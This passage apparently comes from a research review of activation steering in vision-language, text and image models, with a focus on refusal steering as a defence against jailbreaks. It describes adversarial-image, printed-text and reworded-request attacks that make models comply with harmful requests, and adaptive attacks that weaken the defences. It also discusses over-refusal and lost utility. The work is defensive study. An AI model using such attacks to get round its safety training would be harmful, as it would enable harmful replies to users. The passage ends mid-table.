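| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 97.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
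| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 66.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

Molmo2 refuses nearly everything without centring, but with centring the same kind of text-derived direction distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones fairly well. Centring also reduces refusals of unsafe images in four of the five models, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. Gemma3 is the exception, perhaps because centring also affects the length of the step. Centring with eight coloured images works almost as well as with 128.

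The choice of layer matters too. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer, Gemma3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of unsafe images, and InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%. When they removed the rule against steering on negative readings, refusals hardly changed, but MMMU-Pro accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

D'Incà and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the rest was unsafe. On HADES, a set of harmful images, 88.3% of responses from InternVL 3.5 with MARS contained such a phrase, but a separate safety classifier judged only 79.8% of all responses safe. At least 8.5% of all responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

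With MARS, four of the models keep their accuracy on MMMU, the original version of the exam, to within 0.1 points. But Qwen3.5 falls from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a loss of a quarter, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro, a loss of almost a third. D'Incà and colleagues nevertheless call this "modest over-refusal" and say in the abstract that MARS preserves utility. Without centring, Qwen3.5 still scores only 25.8% on MMMU-Pro, so centring is not the main cause. Qwen3.5 also has the lowest refusal rate on safe ViSU images, which shows that a test on image descriptions can miss serious damage to other tasks.

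MARS also works on videos, though not equally well in every model. D'Incà and colleagues paired unsafe videos with harmlessly worded requests and measured how often the models refused:

| Model | Unsteered | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2% | 78.2% |

InternVL 3.5 still answers almost nine requests in ten. With SASA, which trains a safety classifier on multimodal data, the same model refuses 76.9% of them. The test has no safe videos, so it does not measure over-refusal.

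### Harmless words with risky pictures

The wording of a request strongly affects whether models refuse it, even when the image is the same. D'Incà and colleagues found that the five unsteered models refused 77% to 97% of explicitly harmful requests paired with HADES images. Refusals fell to between 17% and 65% when the requests neutrally asked how to perform the activity in the image.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem cross-modal safety drift in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a user asks for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item", and the picture shows a pistol. Qwen3-VL responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in the picture. Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe responses and concluded that the model had overlooked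 the dangerous element in 37% of them and, in the other 63%, had responded to it without recognising the risk.

Xiao and colleagues derived their steering vector only partly from text. It is the average activation for explicitly harmful text that the model refuses, minus the average for risky image-text pairs that it fails to refuse. They added the vector to the model's activations for risky pairs and for harmless questions about pictures, then measured the change in the log odds that the answer would begin with a refusal. Vectors from most layers made refusal more likely for both kinds of input, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, the increase was much larger for the risky pairs. They interpret these vectors as an early form of "safety awareness" that leads the model to process risk before the later layers produce a refusal.

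A simpler explanation for the selective effect is that the vector represents only refusal, and risky pairs start out closer to refused text than harmless questions do. Suppose the average activation at some layer is 10 for refused text, 4 for risky pairs and 1 for harmless questions. The vector is then 10 − 4 = 6. Adding it moves the risky pairs to an average of 10, the same as refused text, but moves the harmless questions only to 7. The selectivity still suggests that the model already distinguishes the two kinds of input at this layer, since the same vector is added to both.

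The unrefined vectors can also reduce general performance. In Gemma-3-12B, one such vector reduced unsafe responses on SIUO, whose texts and images are dangerous only in combination, from 68.9% to 11.4%. But it also lowered the score on MME, the general test with yes-or-no questions, from 2111 to 2002. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the vector to keep its effect on risky pairs while interfering less with harmless questions. With the refined vector, 23.4% of SIUO responses were unsafe and the MME score was 2084. The share of SIUO responses that were both safe and helpful also rose from 33.7% to 61.0%, so the improvement doesn't come only from more refusals. Unlike MARS, this refinement requires risky and harmless image data.

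### Shared representations inside the language model

In the VLMs built from text-only models, all these interventions take place inside the language model, after the connector. Successful transfer therefore shows that the language model's layers process some information from pictures and text in compatible ways, but not that the vision encoder represents redness or danger along a corresponding direction.

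Refusal is a particularly weak test of shared meaning because it is a response rather than a property of the picture. A vector that made the model refuse every request would also raise its refusal rate for unsafe images. MARS provides better evidence because a direction computed from text generally gives higher readings for unsafe images than for safe ones. But D'Incà and colleagues take these readings at the last token of the input, where the language model has already combined the picture with the instruction, so the activation may contain something close to a verbal summary of the picture.

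A more direct test would take the readings at the image tokens. In many VLMs, the image comes before the question and each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the question cannot affect the image tokens. If the text-derived direction still separated safe images from unsafe ones there, the model would have to represent something related to danger before processing the question. The colour and emotion experiments steered image tokens but measured the effect on the answer.

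Training a model on images and text together from the start can also produce task representations that work for both, so starting from a text-only model cannot explain every case of transfer. Luo and colleagues also tested Mantis-Fuyu, whose underlying model was trained this way and uses only a linear projection in place of a vision encoder. On questions about pictures, activations from written examples gave 31% accuracy, compared with 20% for activations from image examples.

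## Safety steering with multimodal contrasts

Vectors computed from text can fail against attacks made through images. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested two such vectors against adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has altered to make a model comply with harmful requests. Qwen2-VL complied with 67% of harmful requests when given these images. A refusal vector computed from text reduced this to 29%, but a vector computed from text jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, did not reduce it. Including images in the contrast set may help, but the two sides of such a set are harder to match.

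### Matching the request, picture and typography

Harmful and harmless examples can differ in the wording of the request, what the picture shows, and any words printed in the picture. Some safety benchmarks print the harmful words in the picture alongside a neutral request. If the harmless examples are ordinary photographs with typed questions, the mean difference will reflect printed text as well as harm.

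Suppose that harm adds (3, 0) to an activation, printed text adds (0, 4), and a harmless typed question gives (0, 0). Subtracting harmless typed questions from harmful printed requests gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Different inputs then have these readings along it:

| Input | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless typed question | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful typed request | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
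| Harmless recipe printed in the picture | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
| Harmful request printed in the picture | (3, 4) | 5 |

A defence based on this vector would react more strongly to the recipe than to the harmful typed request. If both groups had words printed in the same style, the difference would be (3, 0) and the recipe would score 0. Noise, masking and computer-generated pictures cause the same problem when they appear in only one group, because the vector may represent an odd-looking image instead of harm. If only one group has harmful wording, the vector may not reflect the picture.

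### Directions from adversarial images

Wang and colleagues' defence, ASTRA, keeps most of the picture the same on both sides of the contrast:

1. Make 16 adversarial images from ordinary photographs.
2. Hide random sets of visual tokens and measure how this changes the probability that the model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". Use a linear model to estimate each token's contribution.
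3. Mask the 15 tokens that contribute most.
4. Run the intact and masked versions with an empty request, and subtract the last-token activation for the masked version from that for the intact one. Average the differences to get the vector *v*.

VTI, by contrast, masks patches at random.

During generation, ASTRA changes the activation *h* of each new token to

*h′* = *h* − *α* max(*c*, 0) ‖*h*‖ *u*

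Here *u* is *v* scaled to length one, and *c* is the cosine similarity between *u* and *h* − *h*₀. The average *h*₀ comes from the model's descriptions of 21 ordinary photographs and serves the same purpose as centring in MARS. If *c* is zero or negative, the activation stays the same. Otherwise the step grows with *c*, unlike in MARS. At *α* = 7, the setting for Qwen2-VL, a cosine of 0.1 moves the activation by 70% of its own length, far more than projection removal would.

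Wang and colleagues compared several vectors on Qwen2-VL, using the smallest of their four perturbation sizes:

| Vector | With centring | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% |
| Random | Yes | 64.6% |
| Adversarial image minus empty image | No | 60.9% |
| Adversarial image minus masked version | No | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image minus empty image | Yes | 46.8% |
| Adversarial image minus masked version | Yes | 6.1% |

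The contrast with an empty image probably performs poorly because it includes everything that distinguishes a picture from no picture. The masked contrast performs much better, but the tokens that encourage compliance may also be the strangest-looking ones. To separate these two properties, a further control could compare adversarial images with images that contain equally strong random noise, since both would look odd but only the adversarial ones would encourage harmful replies.

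Other tests suggest that the vector represents more than the presence of an unusual image. It also worked against a text-only attack, reducing harmful replies from 93% to 15% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 82% to 31% in Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests with adversarial images and ASTRA, compared with 13.6% with ordinary photographs and no defence, so ASTRA does more than cancel the effect of the altered pixels. The vector transferred less consistently to printed words, reducing harmful replies from 44% to 11% in MiniGPT-4 but only from 39% to 34% in Qwen2-VL.

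The defence is also much weaker if the attacker knows the vector and settings. In that test, the defended Qwen2-VL gave harmful replies to 58% of requests, compared with 67% for the undefended model under ordinary attack.

### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

ASTRA can still alter a harmless activation that happens to have a positive reading. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, try to rule this out with a method called NullSteer. They collect activations from harmless image-text pairs as the columns of a matrix *H* and require the edit, a matrix *Δ*, to satisfy

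*ΔH* = 0

To enforce this, they write *Δ* = *MP*, where *M* is a learned matrix and *P* projects onto the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to every column of *H*. The steered activation is

*h′* = *h* + *λMPh*

For example, suppose the harmless activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0). Their second coordinate is 0, so *P* keeps only the second coordinate. Suppose also that *M* maps (0, 1) to (−2, 1), which points towards refusal, and that *λ* = 1.

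| Input | Activation | After *P* | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in *H* | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (−4, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Harmless, new | (4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (3, 1) |

The first input stays the same for any *M* and *λ*, whereas a constant steering vector would have moved it as far as the harmful input. The harmful activation moves along both axes, including the one that harmless activations occupy. The condition therefore restricts which part of an activation can trigger a change, but not the direction of the change. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as restricting the steering directions.

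The guarantee covers only activations in *H* and their weighted sums, as the third input shows. Zhu and colleagues report that the benefit levels off at about eight harmless activations. Eight vectors span very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a new harmless activation will almost certainly have a component outside their span. With many more vectors, there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all of them. The method then has to use directions in which harmless activations vary very little, which makes the protection approximate.

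Zhu and colleagues train *M* to move harmful activations towards refusal. They say another term in the objective suppresses harmful directions, but as printed, that term rewards changes that resemble those directions. Either the formula or the definition of the directions presumably has a sign error.

The table compares the two defences at the smallest perturbation size. XSTest consists of safe text prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones, and MM-Vet tests general ability with images.

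| Model | Defence | Harmful replies | XSTest prompts answered | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 44.6% | 87.6% | 19.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | ASTRA | 9.1% | 87.6% | 20.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | NullSteer | 7.6% | 87.8% | 21.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 51.8% | 98.0% | 32.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ASTRA | 4.6% | 98.8% | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | NullSteer | 3.2% | 98.8% | 31.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 67.3% | 73.6% | 49.1 |
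| Qwen2-VL | ASTRA | 6.1% | 74.0% | 48.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | NullSteer | 4.2% | 74.5% | 49.0 |

Both defences greatly reduce harmful replies without increasing over-refusal on XSTest. NullSteer leads ASTRA by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, or about two of the 110 harmful test requests. NullSteer's scores on harmless tasks differ slightly from the undefended model's, so either it changes some harmless activations or the difference comes from randomness in sampling.

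### Refusal that the user configures

Some users want a model to refuse requests that are harmless but outside its job. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CR-VLM, a method that steers a model to refuse everything outside a scope the user specifies. The scopes in the experiments are school subjects, so a model might answer biology questions and refuse the rest.

Yang and colleagues compute the refusal vector by running each out-of-scope question and picture twice, once unchanged and once followed by a fixed refusal such as "Sorry,", and taking the mean difference. Because the question and picture are the same in both runs, the vector cannot represent an odd image. However, it may represent having just written "Sorry" as much as a decision to refuse.

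Adding this vector to every activation would also affect permitted questions. Yang and colleagues therefore train a small network on 200 permitted and 200 out-of-scope examples. It predicts a change for each activation, and a gate between 0 and 1 scales that change. The training objective has four parts:

- Out-of-scope activations should move to where the refusal vector would put them.
- Permitted activations should stay the same, with the gate near 0.
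- The average changes for the two groups should be perpendicular.
- The predicted shift between the groups should resemble one computed from images alone.

CR-VLM needs new training for each scope, and the experiments test only one restriction at a time. Human raters found that it refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions across four models and six subject settings. It wrongly refused at most 0.5% of permitted questions on ScienceQA and 10.5% on MMMU. Stating the restriction in the system prompt produced almost no refusals on ScienceQA. Fine-tuning on the same small dataset was much less consistent, though it sometimes produced more refusals than CR-VLM.

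Without the perpendicularity term, LLaVA-1.5 still refused at least 93% of out-of-scope questions, but it also refused 80.5% to 100% of permitted ones. Deciding when to refuse is therefore harder than producing refusals. CR-VLM learns when to refuse with a non-linear network, so its success, like SteerVLM's, is weak evidence for a single direction.

It is also weak evidence that the picture influences the decision, since a question's wording often reveals its subject. The image-based term increased the average similarity between the predicted and image-only representations, but the cosines were still only 0.02 to 0.25.

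### Refusal for lack of visual evidence

A model should also decline to answer when a picture lacks the information needed, for example when a user asks what a stranger in a photograph does for a living. The question is harmless, and a different picture might contain the answer. A safety refusal depends on the harm an answer could cause, so clearer evidence would not make the answer acceptable.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues study this kind of refusal in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), using MoHoBench, a set of questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying pictures. They compute the mean difference in last-token activations between questions the model refused and questions it answered. They match the two groups by type of question, such as false-premise or subjective, but not by picture or wording. Because every question in both groups is unanswerable, the vector represents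 the model's tendency to refuse such questions, not the difference between sufficient and insufficient evidence.

Suresh and colleagues compare this vector with two controls of the same strength at the same layer. One is a random vector, and the other is a mean difference taken after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels within each type of question. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points on 900 test questions. The control values for Qwen2.5-VL come from subtracting published differences.

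| Model | Told to refuse if evidence is insufficient | Unsteered refusal | Refusal vector | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | No | 13.9% | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Yes | 40.9% | +8.3 | −3.6 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 26.6% | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 65.4% | +3.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 34.7% | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
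| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 65.0% | +9.7 | −1.9 | −0.7 |

The random vector shows that an arbitrary disturbance of this size does not increase refusal. The shuffled vector comes from the same kind of activations and question types, so its failure suggests that the real labels matter. Together, these controls provide better evidence of a specific effect than most steering studies do. But Suresh and colleagues tested only one vector of each kind per model, and neither control shows whether the model has recognised that evidence is missing.

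Steering turned some answers into refusals, and 43% to 82% of these refusals cited a lack of evidence, depending on the model and instruction. Most of the rest gave no clear reason, and very few cited safety. Steering also turned some refusals into answers.

To check for over-refusal, Suresh and colleagues asked the three models to describe the pictures, and none refused any of the 704 requests, with or without steering. This is an easy test, because even models fine-tuned to refuse up to 95% of the unanswerable questions refused no requests for descriptions. A harder test would ask the same question about two similar pictures, only one of which contains the answer.

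### Counting refusals

Wang and colleagues detect refusals on XSTest by searching for common refusal phrases. This method can miss refusals that are worded unexpectedly, and it can count unsafe replies as refusals, as happened in the tests of MARS. A classifier that looks for harmful content does not distinguish refusals from harmless but irrelevant replies. For example, when a user asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, one model defended by ASTRA neither answered nor refused, but described a lizard in the picture.

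Judge models can make finer distinctions, but the results depend on their instructions. Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to count any response that begins with a rejection as a refusal. Suresh and colleagues' judge separates refusals based on evidence, those based on safety and those with no stated reason, and also marks replies that mix refusing with answering. One fine-tuned model gave mixed replies 33% of the time, so its 84% refusal rate greatly overstates how often it simply declined. Checking judges against people is therefore useful. For CR-VLM, the human and DeepSeek-V3 refusal rates differ by up to 6.5 points.

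Refusals of harmful or forbidden requests mean little without the corresponding figure for acceptable ones. Yang and colleagues combine the refusal rate *R* on forbidden questions with the over-refusal rate *O* on permitted ones:

score = 2*R*(1 − *O*) / (*R* + 1 − *O*)

In the biology test, LLaVA-1.5 without the perpendicularity term has *R* = 0.95 and *O* = 0.97, which gives a score of 0.06. With the term, *O* is about 0.005 and the score is 0.97. Reporting both rates is still better than reporting the score alone, because different mixtures of errors can produce the same score.

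The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones. XSTest contains only text, and MM-Vet uses ordinary images, so neither can show whether ASTRA or NullSteer reacts to altered pixels alone. Harmless questions about adversarial images would test this, and harmless printed text would test for the same reaction to typography. The harmful requests should vary too. *SteerProbe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reformulating requests without changing their intent raised the average rate of harmful replies under steering defences from 7.43% to 18.36%.

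## The same method on text and on images

Studies of text models and studies of image models usually differ in concept, method and metric, so comparing their results doesn't show whether linear steering works better in one kind of model than in the other. A few papers apply the same method to both, which removes one of these differences.

### Moving a whole distribution

A mean-difference vector shifts every activation by the same amount. This moves the average of one group onto the average of the other but leaves the first group's spread unchanged. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced activation transport (AcT), which also adjusts the spread. It treats each coordinate of the activation separately. If a coordinate has a Gaussian distribution with mean *m*ₐ and standard deviation *σ*ₐ in the source group,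 and mean *m*ᵦ and standard deviation *σ*ᵦ in the target group, the map from one distribution to the other is

*T*(*a*) = *m*ᵦ + (*σ*ᵦ/*σ*ₐ)(*a* − *m*ₐ)

When the two spreads are equal, the map simply adds *m*ᵦ − *m*ₐ, which is that coordinate of the mean-difference vector. Suppose instead that a coordinate has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for toxic sentences, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for harmless ones:

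| Original value | Mean shift | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |

The values 0 and 8 each lie two standard deviations from the toxic average. The mean shift puts them eight standard deviations from the harmless average, where the model has probably seen few activations. The Gaussian map keeps them within two standard deviations of that average. The user sets a strength *λ* between 0 and 1, and the result is (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λT*(*a*).

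The main version, Linear-AcT, doesn't assume Gaussian distributions. It sorts the values from each group, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line to the pairs. The paper's formula for the slope divides by the variation of the target values instead of the source values, presumably by mistake. For source values 0, 4 and 8 and target values 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives a slope of 4 instead of 0.25.

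Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the maps for earlier layers already applied. They also tested Mean-AcT, which follows the same procedure but uses only a mean shift, so comparing the two shows what the rescaling adds. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Test | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
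| Toxic continuations, Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Rescaling makes no real difference to toxicity and helps only slightly with truthfulness, but it matters more for choosing the strength. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about seven chosen concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at about *λ* = 1, where 87% of sentences contained the concept, and Mean-AcT at about *λ* = 2.5.

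The image experiments used fast versions of SDXL and FLUX.1 that need only four denoising steps. The source group contained ordinary captions, and the target group contained the same captions with words describing a style added. At full strength, Linear-AcT raised the share of SDXL images that CLIP classified as having the style from about 12% to 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Full strength also worked best in FLUX.1. By contrast, the best strength for ITI-C, which adds a classifier's weight vector, was 2 in SDXL, 1 in FLUX.1 and about 5 for inducing concepts in text.

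Prompts that name a style already produce it, so steering adds finer control over its strength. Steering is more useful for leaving objects out, because a caption that ends "without a pink elephant" often makes these models draw one. AcT suppressed such objects more effectively than ITI-C and preserved more of the rest of the picture.

### Training all the maps together

AcT fits each map without accounting for its effect on later layers. Its successor, LinEAS, trains all the maps together. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) measures the mismatch in each coordinate by sorting the steered and target values and averaging the squared gaps between them. In the example above, the mean shift gives −3, 1 and 5 where the target values are 0, 1 and 2, so the mismatch is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The Gaussian map's mismatch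 is 0. LinEAS minimises the sum of these mismatches over all coordinates and layers.

The language-model experiments used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The toxicity figures below come from TET, a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25% of the answers right.

| Method | Toxic replies, Gemma2-2B | MMLU, Gemma2-2B | Toxic replies, Qwen-7B | MMLU, Qwen-7B |
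|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 13.4% | 53.0% | 25.2% | 74.3% |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 12.3% | 53.2% | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Mean difference, middle layer | 14.0% | 51.5% | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| Mean difference, every layer | 2.4% | 26.9% | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 7.8% | 52.4% | 16.0% | 73.6% |
| LinEAS | 4.0% | 52.2% | 15.4% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 52.6% | 6.6% | 74.1% |

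Adding the mean difference at every layer reduces toxicity in Gemma2-2B the most, but only by ruining the model. Mean-AcT also shifts many layers by a mean difference, yet it lowered the same model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points. One likely reason is that Mean-AcT computes each shift after applying the earlier ones, which avoids making the same change repeatedly. The two papers used different amounts of data and different layers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a mean difference can perform poorly because of how researchers apply it.

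LinEAS outperformed Linear-AcT on TET in three of the four language models tested and did slightly worse in DeepSeek-7B. Fine-tuning had an unfair advantage because its reward came from the same classifier that scored the test. Prompting was weak against toxicity but worked well when Gemma2-2B had to include two concepts in one text. The model succeeded 17% of the time with a prompt, 19% with two LinEAS maps applied in succession, and 1.3% with two Linear-AcT maps.

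On a one-step image generator, the average similarity between the pictures and a description of the intended style was nearly the same with LinEAS (0.30) and Linear-AcT (0.29). But when ten people chose among pictures from LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI-C, they preferred LinEAS 63% of the time.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds an input-dependent steering strength to LinEAS. When the training objective only rewarded moving source examples towards the target group, the strengths were all close to 1, which is equivalent to ordinary LinEAS. The method therefore also penalises changes to examples that need no steering.

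### The smallest edit that switches a concept

*MidSteer*, a May 2026 paper from the group that developed CASteer, starts from a requirement and derives the edit. It considers affine edits, *f*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, and looks for the one that changes activations least in average squared distance while satisfying a constraint on covariance. Let *Z* be 1 for examples with a concept and 0 for the rest. If a share *p* of examples have the concept, then

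Cov(*X*, *Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average with the concept − average without it)

This is the mean-difference vector multiplied by a number. Each of three constraints gives a different edit:

| Edit | Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, an earlier method | Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*) = 0 | Remove a concept |
| LEACE-Switch | Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*) = −Cov(*X*, *Z*) | Swap examples with and without it |
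| MidSteer | Cov(*f*(*X*), *Z*₁) = Cov(*X*, *Z*₂) | Turn concept 1 into concept 2 |

For a single concept, LEACE and LEACE-Switch have the form

*f*(*x*) = *x* − *β* (*w* · (*x* − *μ*)) *v*

where *μ* is the average activation, *v* is the mean difference, and *β* is 1 for removal and 2 for switching. The vector *w* measures the concept. It is *Σ*⁻¹*v*, scaled so that *w · v* = 1, where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit thus reads the concept along one direction and changes it along another.

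The earlier example of stripes and brightness shows why this helps. The first activation was stripes plus brightness and the second was brightness alone, so *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, −1). Suppose half the pictures have stripes, whatever their brightness. For two pictures of brightness 3, the edits give:

| Edit | Striped, (4, 3) | Plain, (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection removal | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
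| LEACE | (3.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| Reflection, as in CASteer | (−4, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| LEACE-Switch | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

Projection removal makes the pictures indistinguishable but also removes the brightness from the first number. LEACE makes them indistinguishable with a much smaller change. LEACE-Switch swaps them exactly, whereas reflection moves both to values that no real picture has.

If the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, *w* points along *v*. LEACE then reduces to projection removal and LEACE-Switch to reflection. *MidSteer* presents this as proof that standard steering is a special case, but the proof doesn't cover adding a constant vector. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the activations' covariance with any label, so it cannot remove or reverse that covariance.

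LEACE-Switch works in both directions, so it also turns motorcycles into horses when the user only wants to turn horses into motorcycles. MidSteer measures the amount of "horse" and replaces it with the same amount of "motorcycle". If these concepts lie along two perpendicular axes, a horse at (3, 0) moves to (0, 3) and a motorcycle at (0, 3) doesn't move.

The horse-to-motorcycle test is the same for SDXL and the language model Llama-2-7B. Each cell below lists the "horse" score, then the "motorcycle" score. SDXL's scores are CLIP scores, and Llama-2's are ratings out of 10 by GPT-4o-mini.

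| Method and strength | SDXL, horse prompts | SDXL, motorcycle prompts | Llama-2, horse prompts | Llama-2, motorcycle prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.0, 49.1 | 51.8, 70.7 | 9.8, 0.1 | 0.0, 9.7 |
| Reflection, 2 | 52.1, 69.5 | 68.3, 52.9 | 2.2, 7.6 | 0.9, 9.2 |
| LEACE-Switch, 2 | 51.2, 68.8 | 67.6, 53.3 | 3.9, 6.0 | 3.6, 6.3 |
| MidSteer, 1 | 51.2, 68.7 | 51.9, 70.7 | 9.7, 0.1 | 0.0, 9.8 |
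| MidSteer, 3 | 49.2, 67.2 | 52.0, 70.6 | 0.1, 9.5 | 0.0, 9.8 |

MidSteer leaves motorcycles unchanged in both models, as the theory predicts. A strength of 1 should produce a complete switch, but it does so only in SDXL and has almost no effect on Llama-2. This may be because the edits apply to attention outputs. SDXL receives most information about the prompt through its cross-attention layers, whereas in Llama-2 information about the word "horse" also passes through the network outside the attention outputs.

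At strength 3, which suits Llama-2, SDXL also turns cows, but not pigs or dogs, into motorcycles. Its pictures for cow prompts score 51.0 for "cow" and 66.7 for "motorcycle", while Llama-2's texts about cows still score 9.7 out of 10 for "cow". So the best strength for one model can be far too strong for another, even when the method defines strength 1 the same way for both.

The safety results are less consistent. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score in Llama-2 from 0.371 to 0.281, while reflection-type steering failed to lower it. In Qwen2.5-14B at the same strength, MidSteer lowered the score only from 0.265 to 0.256, while the simpler method lowered it to 0.239. When used to turn violence into peace in SDXL at strength 5, MidSteer suppressed violence more than the simpler method, but it had a lower peace score (94.0 against 96.5) and changed the pictures more (an FID of 135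 against 122). The paper's text lists MidSteer's peace score as the highest, which contradicts its table.

### How reliable steering is in text

Text steering is often unreliable, so the image steering results are not disappointing by comparison. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It starts from earlier evidence that a vector can work on average but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

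An average can hide such reversals. Suppose two contrast pairs give differences of (4, 0) and (−2, 0). The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the wrong direction for the second pair. In the thesis, steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and the vector separated the positive and negative examples well. Researchers could check both before steering. Different prompt styles also gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, as with the constant vectors for legible text in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

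Image models have problems similar to those of text models. In one GAN, for example, a vector that made a jellyfish redder did not do the same to a goldfinch. In vision-language models, a vector meant to make the model refuse unanswerable questions turned some refusals into answers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tries to predict which concepts a mean difference can steer in language models. The test applies the model's final output layer to activations from earlier layers and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. In five models, a concept's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. Continents scored about 0.7 and were easy to steer, while number parity (odd or even) scored close to 0 and was almost impossible to steer. In the largest Pythia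 model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, only 9 of 23 concepts were steerable.

Billa distinguishes three cases:

- If even a small non-linear network cannot recover the answer from the activations, no steering method should work at that layer.
- If the network can recover the answer but the output layer cannot, a mean difference should fail, though other methods might work.
- If the output layer can already read the answer, a mean difference should work.

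In Gemma-2-2B, the output layer could not decode any of five broader groups of concepts from the first 16 of 26 layers, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. Researchers who tried only the middle layer might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent these concepts linearly.

The correlation is partly mechanical, because Billa measures success by the probability of one target word, and a vector that already points towards that word at the output layer raises its probability almost directly. Broad behaviours may follow a different pattern, and in a small Llama model a refusal vector did work at the middle layer. The prediction also failed across concepts whose questions had different formats, where the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Image generators have no vocabulary at their output, so this test can't be applied to them directly.

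### Curved concepts in language models

Curved concept paths also occur in text. Billa cites a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues on concepts that span several dimensions. A well-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle.

Averaging the differences between contrasting pairs can fail to give a direction when concepts lie on a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around it, and a researcher wants a vector for "the next day". The contrast set pairs Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday, and so on to Sunday with Monday. The seven differences lead back to the start, so their average is zero. Rotating the activation by a seventh of a turn would work for every day.

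*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* found curved geometry in the image model FLUX.1, and *Curveball Steering* found it in language models too. So if a concept direction in an image model isn't traversable, that isn't evidence that text models are more linear. A fair test would use the same ordered concept, such as age or size, in both kinds of model.

### Comparisons across kinds of model

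The three kinds of model differ in almost every part of an experiment:

| Model | How clean a contrast can be | Where the vector enters | How researchers score success | Main known failure | Strongest simple baseline |
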